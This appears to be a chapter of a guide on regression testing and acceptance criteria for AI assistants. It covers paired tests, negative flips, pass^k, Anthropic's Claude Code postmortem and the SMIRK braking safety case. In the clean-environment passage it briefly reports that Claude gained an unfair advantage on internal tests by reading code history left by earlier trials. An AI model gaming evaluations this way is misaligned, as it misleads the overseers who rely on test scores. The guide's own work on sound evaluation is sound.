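The baseline is useful only if the bank knows exactly what produced it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends recording the task, the trial, the versions of everything involved, the budget, and how the run ended. For an agent, the record also includes the prompts, tools, memory, checks, rules for recovering from errors, and the points where a person steps in. Without these details, the bank may notice a drop but be unable to tell which change caused it.

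The bank should also keep an older baseline, such as the first version it released. If ten successive versions each score half a point lower than the last, each drop may look like noise, even though the assistant has become five points worse.

In a clean environment, nothing from an earlier trial (one run of the system on one test case) can affect the next. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes gained an unfair advantage on internal tests by reading the history of code changes from earlier trials. At the bank, a payment dispute left in the test database could make case 2 pass even if the assistant did nothing. If trials share a computer and it runs out of memory, several cases may also fail together for reasons unrelated to the assistant.

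The judge has to stay the same too. If the bank updates the model behind it, the bank should use the new judge to regrade the old assistant's saved answers. Otherwise it can't tell whether a change in scores comes from the assistant or the judge.

A new failure may mean that the assistant got worse, that the grader rejected a good answer, that the stored answer is out of date, or that the case sometimes fails by chance. To find out which, someone has to read the old and new answers side by side. If the assistant now quotes the wrong transfer limit, the bank should block the change. If it declines a football question in fewer words but still says what it can help with, the bank can accept the change and correct the grader. If a regression is real but minor, the assistant's owner can accept it because of improvements elsewhere, and should record the reason.

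If the bank revises the prompt to fix a failure, it has to rerun all the cases, because the fix is also a change. Each round of fixes also makes the suite a less independent measure of the assistant, because the bank is fitting the prompt to the cases.

### Regression suites and unmastered tasks

Anthropic distinguishes between regression suites, which the system should pass almost completely, and capability suites, which contain tasks it cannot yet do reliably. A drop in the regression score is a sign that something has broken, while a low capability score is normal at first, and the team works to raise it. If the suites are mixed, progress on difficult tasks can cancel out losses on tasks that customers already depend on.

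When the system passes a capability case reliably, the case can move to the regression suite. The bank might require ten passes in ten trials, on two successive versions. One pass is too little evidence, since a case that the system passes only half the time would have a 50% chance of being admitted. The system would pass such a case ten times in a row in only about one of every thousand sets of ten trials.

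If the bank knowingly accepts a regression, it can move the case from the regression suite back to the unmastered tasks, so that people don't get used to seeing a permanent failure in the suite. If a requirement changes, for instance because the bank stops sending money to Canada, the bank should rewrite or retire the affected cases.

A capability suite can no longer measure improvement once the system passes every solvable case in it. Anthropic gives the example of the code-review company Qodo, which was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because its tests did not include the longer, more complex tasks on which the model had improved. Qodo then built a new set of tests for agents.

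### Two hundred cases, two more passes

Suppose the bank's suite has grown to 200 cases and the supplier releases a new model. The old version of the assistant passes 184 cases (92%) and the new one passes 186 (93%). The total suggests a small improvement, but a comparison of each case gives this result:

| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 174 | 10 | 184 |
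| Old version fails | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Total | 186 | 14 | 200 |

Ten of the 14 failures are new, so customers who had no trouble last week may have trouble now. If the bank had put the 184 passing cases in a regression suite, the new version would have passed only 174 of them, or 94.6%, which would have prompted someone to look.

McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, can show whether the new version is better or worse overall. It uses only the cases whose verdict changed. Let $b$ be the number of new failures and $c$ the number of new passes. If the two versions are equally good, a changed case is as likely to be a loss as a gain, so the 22 changes should behave like 22 tosses of a coin. The test statistic is

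$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(10-12)^2}{22} \approx 0.18.$$

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance about 5% of the time, so 0.18 is no evidence of a difference. Kübler and colleagues prefer an exact version of the test that looks only for a decline. If each of the 22 changes were as likely to be a loss as a gain, there would be at least 10 losses 74% of the time. That probability falls below 5% only at 16 or more losses.

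The bank can't conclude from this that the change is safe. The test concerns the overall pass rate and treats a wrong transfer limit and a clumsy refusal as equal losses. It also has little power with so few cases. Kübler and colleagues' analysis implies that a team needs about

$$N \approx \frac{6.2\,p}{\delta^2}$$

cases to detect a fall of $\delta$ in the pass rate four times out of five, where $p$ is the share of cases whose verdict changes. This assumes a test with a 5% risk of a false alarm. For the bank $p = 22/200 = 0.11$, so it would need about 270 cases to detect a fall of five points and 1,700 to detect a fall of two.

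Comparing results case by case can make small changes much easier to detect when most verdicts stay the same. Kübler and colleagues tested a Llama model that stored its intermediate results at lower precision to save memory, and its accuracy fell by 0.79 points. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions would have given the difference a standard error of about 0.44 points, making the result borderline. The paired comparison reduced the standard error to 0.19 points, and a fall that large would then occur by chance less than once in 50,000 times. They also report detecting a 0.3-point fall in a larger model, but this evidence is weaker because they ran three tests, with p-values of 2.5%, 4.6% and 7.6%, and counted a positive result on any of them.

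Counting changed verdicts is not enough to detect a decline. In the same experiments, another low-precision version changed 8.7% of the verdicts with no loss of accuracy, while the version that got worse changed 9.0%.

To save money, Kübler and colleagues suggest removing questions whose results are unlikely to change. They ran one benchmark ten times with some added randomness and found that nearly half the questions always passed or always failed. The other questions accounted for more than 85% of the changed results caused by each of two low-precision versions of the model. Removing the stable questions is sensible for a large benchmark that compares overall accuracy, but it would be a mistake for cases that must never fail, because they should pass every time and so would be among those removed.

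Ma and colleagues argue that teams should define regression tests over slices of the data, with a threshold for each slice, because single predictions change too often to treat every change as a bug. In their study, 10.9% of predictions went from right to wrong. Toxic discussions made up 42.5% of one collection but accounted for 90% of its regressions. The bank could use thresholds for most of its suite and still require certain cases, such as those about transfer limits, to pass individually.

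Checking slices separately creates more chances for a false alarm. Suppose eight of the ten new failures concern payment disputes, where only one case has improved. If each of those nine changes were equally likely to be a failure or an improvement, eight or more would be failures about 2% of the time. But if the bank checked ten slices, the chance that at least one would look this bad could be nearly 20%. The simplest remedy is to write new cases about payment disputes and test both versions on them.

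### Negative flips

Yan and colleagues call a case that goes from right to wrong a negative flip, and define the negative flip rate as the share of all cases that do this:

$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}(\text{old version right and new version wrong on case } i).$$

The bank's rate is $10/200 = 5\%$. Some researchers divide by the number of cases the old version got right, which would give $10/184 = 5.4\%$, so published rates are not always comparable.

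Large improvements in accuracy do not remove negative flips. When Yan and colleagues replaced AlexNet, an early image classifier, with the far more accurate ResNet-152, about 3% of the images still went from right to wrong. New errors can bother users more than old ones because, as Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) point out in *MUSCLE*, people learn what a system can handle and work around its mistakes. The paper therefore also counts cases in which both versions are wrong in different ways.

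Language models had widely varying rates in the most recent measurements. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, used models to grade how relevant a passage is to a search query on a scale from 0 to 3, then compared the grades with human ones. They kept the prompt fixed and changed only the model. These are some of the results for the simpler of their two prompts, with accuracy taken from one of the two collections and negative flips from both:

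| Update | Accuracy before and after | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 45.0% to 46.7% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | 42.7% to 47.6% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 Flash Lite | 46.8% to 54.1% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 23.0% to 35.9% | 6.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | 58.1% to 42.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 55.8% to 35.6% | 28.0% |

Yu and colleagues describe the last figure as a loss of over a quarter of the older model's correct judgements. Their accuracy figures imply that it is a share of all judgements, so the newer model got wrong nearly half of those the older model had got right. A detailed rubric did not reliably reduce the rate, which rose from 4.8% to 11.5% for the Gemini 2.5 update but fell from 28.0% to 11.5% for the GPT update. Since these models were acting as judges, the bank should also recheck its own judge against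 experts after an update.

Developers who train their own models can reduce negative flips. Yan and colleagues' method, focal distillation, penalises the new model during training when its outputs differ from the old model's, with an extra penalty on examples the old model got right. When the old and new models were two training runs of the same design, this cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the new model's error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. Averaging the outputs of several models reduced the negative flip rate further, to 1.70%, but used about 16 times as many parameters.

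Echterhoff and colleagues adapted the idea to language models. They trained a small set of additional weights for the new model. Where the model being trained predicted the right next word, they kept its output close to the new model's, and where it was wrong, they pulled its output towards the old model's. This removed up to 40% of negative flips in updates such as Llama 1 to Llama 2.

Another option is to keep the old model running and send it the requests that the new one is likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for signs that could identify those requests. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, while measures of how much the two models' outputs differed helped more often with code and harder mathematics. In three examples, they sent the riskiest 10% of requests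 back to the old model. Only one gave a clear gain, of 1.8 points (about three problems) on a set of 164 programming problems. The old model also failed on some requests that the new one would have answered correctly.

The bank buys its model from a supplier, so it probably can't retrain it or read its internal signals. It can ask for a fixed version of the model, test the next version before switching, and adjust the prompt if too many cases fail. It needs to start this work early enough to finish before the supplier retires the old version.

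### When the same system gives different results

So far, the comparison has treated each case as if it either passed or failed. An assistant that picks its words partly at random may pass a case on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. Suppose it passes each of the bank's 200 cases 98% of the time. It will fail about $200 \times 0.02 = 4$ cases in each run, and the chance that it passes all of them is

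$$0.98^{200} \approx 1.8\%.$$

A rule that blocked any version with a failure would therefore block the current assistant 98 times in 100. If the same assistant ran the suite twice, about four cases would change from pass to fail and about four from fail to pass.

Agents vary more from run to run because an early difference affects every later step. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 combinations of model, software and temperature ten times each on 500 programming tasks. For each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores still varied when the temperature was set to zero. An improvement of two or three points in a single run may therefore just be chance.

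An average over several trials gives a better estimate of the success rate, but a customer may care more about consistency. *τ-bench* (2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks, introduced a measure called pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") for this. It is the probability that the system succeeds in all of $k$ trials of the same task, averaged over the tasks. If a task has $n$ trials and $c$ of them succeed, the estimate for that task is

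$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

For example, if the assistant handles a payment dispute correctly in nine of ten trials, the estimated probability that it succeeds in all of three trials is $84/120 = 70\%$. A different measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of $k$ trials succeeds. It is appropriate when a programmer can try several solutions and keep one that works, but not when a customer's refund has to go through the first time.

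The gap between the two can be very large. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, including internal IT support at an online bank. They ran each task 20 times, resetting the database before every attempt and checking it afterwards for wrong, missing or extra changes.

| Model | Average success on one trial | Tasks that succeeded in all 20 trials |
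|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 47.53% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 17.60% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 10.93% |

Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89.35% of the tasks, so it could do most of them, but not dependably. The averages alone were not enough to predict these results. Claude Opus 5 completed nearly half the tasks every time and was unreliable or unsuccessful on the rest. If it had had a 66.5% chance on every task, it would almost never have succeeded 20 times in a row.

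Bjarnason and colleagues recommend several runs per task, a calculation in advance of how many runs the expected improvement requires, and reporting both pass@k and pass^k. The bank could turn this into a few rules:

- Choose the number of trials before starting, use the same number for both versions, and count them all. Rerunning only the failures until they pass would hide unreliable behaviour, since a case that passes 80% of the time has a 96% chance of passing at least once in two trials.
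- Average the trials for each case before comparing versions. Five trials of 200 cases are not 1,000 separate cases.
- When a case newly fails, run it ten more times on both versions, and leave out the trial that prompted the check. If the old version passes all ten and the new one passes six, the assistant has probably got worse, as a split this lopsided would occur by chance about 4% of the time.
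- For actions that could cost a customer money, treat even one failure as a reason to investigate.

The number of trials needed depends on what the suite is meant to measure. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked small Llama and Qwen models 2,000 questions ten times each, before and after an update. Llama's average accuracy rose by 1.6 points, but by Cacioli's measure it improved on 11.0% of the questions and got worse on 10.3%. Single runs at temperature zero missed 42% of these changes, and a quarter of the changes they did show were noise.

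Cacioli suggests that three trials per question may be enough, which may be true for ranking questions by difficulty across a benchmark but not for deciding whether one case has changed. The study also used a lenient threshold, counting a difference of two passes in ten as a real change. A question that the model always had a 50% chance of answering correctly would show such a difference about half the time, so some of the changes that single runs "missed" may not have happened.

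### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained for about six weeks that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes to the product built around the model. The company had not changed the model's weights.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long periods of thinking sometimes made the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, and it judged the tradeoff worthwhile. After users disagreed, Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and the company reversed the change on April 7. The tests had detected the loss, but Anthropic misjudged how much it mattered.

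On March 26, Anthropic tried to make it cheaper to resume a session that had been idle for more than an hour. The program was supposed to delete the agent's old reasoning once, when the user returned, but a bug caused it to do so again on every later turn. The agent kept working but lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it repeated itself, seemed forgetful and chose odd tools. Anthropic believes the bug also used up customers' usage limits faster.

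The bug had passed reviews by people and software, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by the company's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week, and the fix came on April 10. A list of dimensions like the one used for extreme cases might have included "time since the last message", with values just below and above an hour. The test would also have needed to run for several turns after the pause, because deleting the reasoning once was intended.

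The last change was a prompt edit. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic told it to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression, and Anthropic released the new prompt with the model on April 16. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

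The changes overlapped and affected different users at different times, so they looked like a general and inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and its tests did not reproduce the problems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that some users felt the company's first response implied nothing was wrong. One commenter objected that Anthropic had published benchmark results obtained with one prompt, then changed the prompt without telling users.

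Anthropic has since adopted new release rules:

- For every change to the Claude Code prompt, it will run a broad suite of evaluations on each model and continue to test the effect of individual lines.
- It will apply instructions written for one model only to that model.
- Any change that might reduce intelligence will go through a waiting period, a broader suite and a gradual release.
- More of its staff will use the same version of the program as the public.
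- It will improve its automated code review. When the company tested the review tool on the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug once it had access to the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

These rules address the failures that Anthropic describes, though the company has not published evidence of how well they work. It also does not say how many cases or trials the 3% figure is based on. On a suite like the bank's, a three-point drop would be six cases out of 200, which could easily be chance. A broader suite helps only if it has enough cases or trials to detect a drop of that size.

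### Change plans for medical devices

Anthropic can change its release rules at any time, but a medical device manufacturer in the United States may need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a significant change. This would be slow for a model that improves with new data. The manufacturer can instead describe its planned changes in a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews along with the device. It can then make those changes without a new application for each one.

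Congress gave predetermined change control plans for medical devices a legal basis in December 2022. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for devices that use AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The guidance recommends that a plan describe the planned changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks, individually and together.

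For example, the manufacturer of a program that looks for tumours in scans might expect to retrain it for new types of scanner. The plan would state in advance where the new data will come from, how the manufacturer will keep the test data separate from the training data, and what results the new version must achieve. If the new version misses those targets, the manufacturer does not release it and records the failure. The assessment of combined effects, like the bank's older baseline, is meant to catch changes that are acceptable individually but unacceptable together.

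The bank could borrow the practice of setting its criteria before it sees the results, which makes it harder to excuse an inconvenient failure. But such a plan covers only changes that the manufacturer can describe in advance, so it would suit a scheduled retraining much better than an unannounced update from a supplier. A change outside the plan may need a new application to the FDA, and even a change within it must keep the device within its intended use.

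## What a pass rate shows and when to accept a system

The bank has to know what its pass rate measures to set a sensible release criterion in advance. Suppose the assistant passes 45 of 50 cases. This shows how it handled those 50 messages. For example, it quoted the right fee for Canada and declined to write the cover letter. The bank can estimate from this result that the assistant will fail about one customer message in ten only if the 50 messages were drawn at random from the ones customers really send.

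### Finding faults and estimating failure rates

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes two purposes of testing. In debug testing, testers look for failures so that developers can fix the causes. In acceptance testing, they treat the system as if it were already in use and check whether it fails rarely enough. Zhao compares this to driving lessons and the driving test. An instructor makes a learner repeat the manoeuvres that go badly, so the number of mistakes in a lesson is a poor guide to how the learner usually drives.

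Most of the bank's cases come from complaints, past failures and invented extremes, so they are better suited to debugging than to estimating a failure rate. Counting the faults they reveal does not give a failure rate either, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Zhao cites Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults prevents one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

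The failure rate also depends on the users, because the assistant fails more often when a larger share of the messages it receives are difficult. Recent graduates looking for jobs and flats, for example, may ask more questions like case 6 than other customers do. Engineers use the term "operational profile" for how often each kind of input and condition occurs in use, and a failure rate is meaningful only for a stated profile.

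The bank can estimate its profile from chat logs, although rare kinds of message will hardly appear in them. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) lists this among the inherent difficulties of the field, because inputs can vary in many ways and the data are sparse. Before launch, the bank has no logs. It could use messages that customers sent to its human staff, but people may write differently to a machine.

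A random sample can still concentrate on difficult messages if the bank corrects for this afterwards. Say 5% of last month's messages mention debt or fraud. The bank draws 150 of these at random and 150 of the others, and the assistant fails 18 and 3 of them. The raw failure rate is 7%, but the estimate for all messages is

$$0.05 \times \frac{18}{150} + 0.95 \times \frac{3}{150} = 2.5\%.$$

A plain random sample of 300 would have contained only about 15 messages on debt or fraud. The correction works because both groups, unlike the invented extreme cases, came from real messages.

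### What a random sample can establish

If the 50 messages were a random sample, the bank could calculate a confidence interval. The Wilson interval for an observed pass rate $\hat p$ on $n$ cases is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. For 45 passes out of 50, it runs from about 79% to 96%, so the assistant might fail one message in 25 or one in five. With 450 passes out of 500, the interval narrows to about 87% to 92%. The simpler formula in many textbooks, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, breaks down for very good results. If all 50 cases pass, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, while Wilson's runs from 93% to 100%.

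When there are no failures at all, the bank usually wants to know how high the failure rate could still be. If the true rate is $f$, the chance that $n$ random cases all pass is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 passes in a row, the bank can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. One failure among the 300 would raise that limit to about 1.6%.

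These calculations assume that the cases are independent draws from the same operational profile, that the system stays the same and carries nothing over from one case to the next, and that the oracle is accurate. Zhao warns that 2,000 related observations can contain far less information than 2,000 independent ones. If the bank's 300 messages come from 30 customers and each customer's messages tend to pass or fail together, the sample may provide little more information than 30 independent cases.

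Lenient grading has a similar effect. A model judge that passes 75% of bad answers detects only a quarter of the failures. If it finds none in 300 answers, the upper limit on the true failure rate is about 4%, rather than the 1% that would apply if it detected every failure.

### Failures too rare to measure

The same arithmetic makes it very hard to prove that a serious failure is extremely rare. To show that the assistant mishandles fewer than one payment in a million, the bank would need about three million random cases without a failure. At two minutes a case, checking them by hand would take 100,000 hours.

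Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made this argument about systems such as aircraft controls. Suppose the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight must be no more than $10^{-9}$. If failures occur at a constant rate, the average time to a failure is

$$\frac{10}{-\ln(1-10^{-9})} \approx 10^{10}\ \text{hours}.$$

Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure with a single machine, or 114 years with 10,000 machines. One failure would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

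Butler and Finelli of NASA considered whether developers could instead predict the rate from how quickly a program improves as they remove bugs. They applied a model that makes this kind of prediction to data from an earlier experiment. For one program, the model implied that developers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Systems that rarely receive inputs are an exception. If a system receives only one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, they could test enough inputs in about 16 months, provided they could also check the outputs that fast.

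Self-driving cars raise the same problem. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, calculated that demonstrating reliability could take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. The lowest requirement is for a fleet that has no fatal accidents during the test. To show with 95% confidence that the death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles, a figure given in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, the fleet would need

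$$\frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. GlobalSpec reported that the most any developer had logged at the time was about 1.3 million miles. Fleets have driven much further since, but a new version of the software is a different system, so someone has to justify counting the old version's miles towards it.

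Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. They suggest adding simulation, scenario tests, accelerated testing, mathematical models and pilot studies. Combining such evidence can greatly reduce the amount of testing, because engineers can estimate separately how often a dangerous situation arises and how often the car fails in it. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once in 100,000 miles, and the car avoids a collision in 3,000 random simulations of this, the collision rate from this cause is probably below

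$$\frac{1}{100{,}000} \times \frac{3}{3{,}000} = \frac{1}{100 \text{ million}}$$

per mile. Test drivers would need about 300 million miles to establish the same limit on the road.

Engineers get this saving only if the simulations resemble real encounters, they know how often those encounters occur, and their list of dangerous situations is nearly complete. The last condition is hard to meet. Waymo's test suite, for example, had no match for a quarter of the simulated collisions from road tests.

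Adding a safeguard requires the further assumption that it fails independently of the system it checks. If the bank's assistant mishandles one payment in 1,000 and a separate check misses one bad payment in 1,000, the two together let through one in a million only under that assumption. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can establish such independence by experiment at these very low rates, even for programs written by different teams. A payment that is hard for the assistant to handle may well be hard for the check too. Combined evidence is still much better than mileage alone, but the resulting figure is no more reliable than the weakest assumption behind it.

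### How reuse weakens a test set

A random test set gives a fair estimate of a system's pass rate if the developers finished the system without seeing the test results. If they test 20 equally good versions and keep the one with the highest score, that score is probably too high, because it is partly luck. The score can be inflated even more if they use each result to decide what to build next.

Hoeffding's inequality shows how many cases protect against this. For one model, it limits the chance that the observed pass rate $\hat p$ differs from the true rate $p$ by more than $\varepsilon$:

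$$\Pr(|\hat p - p| > \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

For $k$ models fixed in advance, the chance that at least one estimate is wrong by this much is at most the sum of the individual chances, $2ke^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Keeping it below $\delta$ requires

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For an error of at most five points with 95% confidence ($\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$), testing one model requires about 740 cases and testing 20 models requires about 1,340.

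If a developer chooses the models in turn, the calculation has to include every model that the developer might have built. Suppose the developer learns only whether each version passed or failed. There is one possible first version, two possible second versions, four possible third versions and so on, making $2^{20} - 1$, or about a million, in all. These possibilities do not depend on the test data, so the formula for models fixed in advance applies with $k = 2^{20} - 1$:

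| Models tested | Possible models to cover | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | About 740 |
| 20 fixed in advance | 20 | About 1,340 |
| 20 chosen in turn after pass or fail | 1,048,575 | About 3,510 |

The total grows slowly with $k$ because $k$ is inside a logarithm. A new test set for each of the 20 models would take nearly 27,000 cases in total for the same guarantee. Hoeffding's inequality is also conservative, since it holds for any true pass rate. For a single model that passes about 90% of the time, around 140 cases would give a margin of error of five percentage points.

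The bank couldn't rely on the figure of 3,510 for its ordinary suite even if the suite were large enough and random. Its engineers read every failed answer, which reveals far more than a single pass or fail result. They should keep reading them to understand the failures, but they also need a separate random sample that they don't look at.

*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes software that enforces this separation. One team supplies the test set, writes a condition for passing, and states how many models it expects to test and how reliable the verdicts must be. Another team submits models. A condition might be $n - o > 0.02 \pm 0.01$, where $n$ and $o$ are the accuracies of the new and old models. The new model must then be more than two percentage points more accurate, with the difference estimated to within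 one point. The software calculates the number of test cases needed, using a one-sided version of the inequality that gives slightly lower figures than those above. If the margin of error leaves it unclear whether a model meets the condition, a setting determines whether it passes. After the agreed number of tests, the software requires a new test set and can release the old one to the developers.

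The team needs fewer cases if it replaces the test set as soon as a model passes. Until then, the developers have seen only "fail" results, so only one sequence of earlier results is possible at each step, and about 1,340 cases are enough for 20 models. The team can also reduce labelling by labelling only the cases on which the old and new models disagree. If 10% of predictions change, about 2,190 labels per new model are enough to measure the difference in accuracy to within one percentage point, with 99.99% reliability.

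Based on their work with users, Renggli and colleagues consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels for 32 tests practical, because two to four engineers could produce them in a day at two seconds per label. This works for a classifier because its labels stay valid for every version. But the bank's assistant writes new answers each time, so testing 20 versions on 3,510 messages would require about 70,000 verdicts. The bank would need a model judge, and the judge's errors would add to the five points.

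*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes another way for organisers of machine-learning competitions to limit what competitors learn. They publish a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeat the old score. Blum and Hardt tested this method against an attack in which a competitor submits many sets of random answers to yes-or-no questions, keeps those that score above average, and combines them by majority vote. On the competition site Kaggle's usual leaderboard, which showed every score almost exactly, the combined entry appeared much better than chance, but on fresh data it was right only half the time. With the Ladder method, the attack had little effect.

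The Ladder is weaker against competitors with several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) derives a guarantee that requires the number of test cases to grow in proportion to the number of accounts. The bank would face the same problem if several teams tested on one sample and shared their results.

In practice, reusing test cases can do much less damage than the worst case allows. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions from 200 teams in a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality. The public leaderboard used 3,600 cases, and the final ranking used 8,400 others. The leading 50 submissions tended to score slightly worse on the public cases than on the final ones, a difference that chance could explain. Overfitting would have made their public scores better than their final ones. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who only check whether a new model is clearly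 better than their last already behave much as the Ladder would make them.

One contest is weak evidence, and its competitors saw only scores, not the cases they had failed. The bank can avoid relying on the contest by drawing a new random sample from its logs for each major release, then adding the old sample to the test suite its engineers read.

### Setting the acceptance criteria

The Brazilian project never agreed on an acceptable accuracy, so nobody could decide when its classifier was good enough. The bank should settle its thresholds before it sees the results, and base them on how much harm each kind of failure would do. They might look like this:

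| Possible failure | Test | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| Moves money wrongly or reveals another customer's details | 60 critical cases, ten trials each | No failures |
| Quotes a wrong fee or limit | 300 random questions about fees and limits | No failures |
| Gives a poor answer or refuses wrongly | 300 random messages | At least 279 passes |
| Serves one group of customers much worse | 100 random messages from each slice | At least 85 passes in every slice |

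The system must pass every critical case, because in an average a hundred polite refusals could offset one leaked account. Passing them all does not prove that the system never leaks an account, but a single leak is reason enough to stop the release.

The threshold of 279 passes out of 300 comes from a requirement that at least 90% of answers be good. It is set above 270, which is exactly 90%, because chance strongly affects whether a system reaches a threshold. If the bank used 50 random cases and required 45 passes, it would accept an assistant with a true rate of 85% about 22% of the time and reject one with a true rate of 90% about 38% of the time. With 300 cases and a threshold of 279, an assistant at 90% has less than a 5% chance of being accepted, while one at 95% is accepted about 95% of the time. The bank could demand the same confidence from 50 cases by allowing only one failure,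 but it would then reject the 95% assistant nearly three times out of four.

The bank has chosen a looser rule for slices, meant to catch large differences. Even so, an assistant with a true pass rate of 90% in every slice has a 4% chance of missing the threshold in any given slice, and about a one-in-three chance of missing it in at least one of ten slices. The bank can decide in advance to draw a larger sample from any slice that misses, and to block the release if the larger sample also fails.

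The bank should not treat the other tests this way, because anyone who can keep drawing new samples will eventually get a good result. If the assistant gets 276 passes and the bank wants to release it anyway, the head of support can approve an exception and record the reason. Lowering the threshold to 275 afterwards would hide the decision.

### The SMIRK safety case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) gives a complete example of this process. SMIRK is an automatic braking system for pedestrians that runs only in a driving simulator. Its developers wrote a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. SMIRK's stated use is very narrow: a rural road on a clear day, at up to 70 km/h, with no more than one pedestrian.

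When the radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a model checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A "safety cage" can then reject the detection if the image does not resemble the training data. The developers considered the hazards of missing a pedestrian, which has severe consequences but leaves the driver able to brake, and of braking for no reason, which the driver cannot prevent. They set limits of 7% for missed pedestrians at close range and 0.1% for false detections.

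Engineers who had not helped develop the model tested it on 208,884 images that the developers had kept out of training. The pedestrians in them included children, who did not appear in the training images.

| Measure | Limit used in the test | Model alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a correct detection, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Images with a missed pedestrian, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
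| False detections per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The model alone produced too many false detections. The safety cage brought them under the limit, but it also rejected some real pedestrians, so misses became much more common. If the developers had set only an overall accuracy threshold, they could have accepted the model without the cage.

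Borg and colleagues conclude that the system met all its requirements, but this is doubtful for the last row. The written requirement is that 99% of five-image runs have no more than one miss, so at most 1% can have two or more. The test used a limit of 3% instead. The complete system had two or more misses in 2.3% of runs, so it passed the test but did not meet the written requirement.

The developers checked children separately, and the system met the thresholds for them within 80 m. But in the slice of pedestrians at the edge of the picture, the complete system missed 226 of 1,031, or 22%. Borg and colleagues recorded this as a known problem. If they had applied the 7% limit to every slice, the system would have failed.

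They then tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, chosen to cover every pair of conditions. The system started braking at the first opportunity in all 25, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. In one collision, braking had cut the car's speed from 11 m/s to about 3 m/s. In the other, the pedestrian was running towards the car from 20 m away, and the car had barely slowed from 16 m/s. Both scenarios counted as passes because the criterion was to start braking, not to avoid a collision. The system never braked in the 13 scenarios with objects such as cones and cubes.

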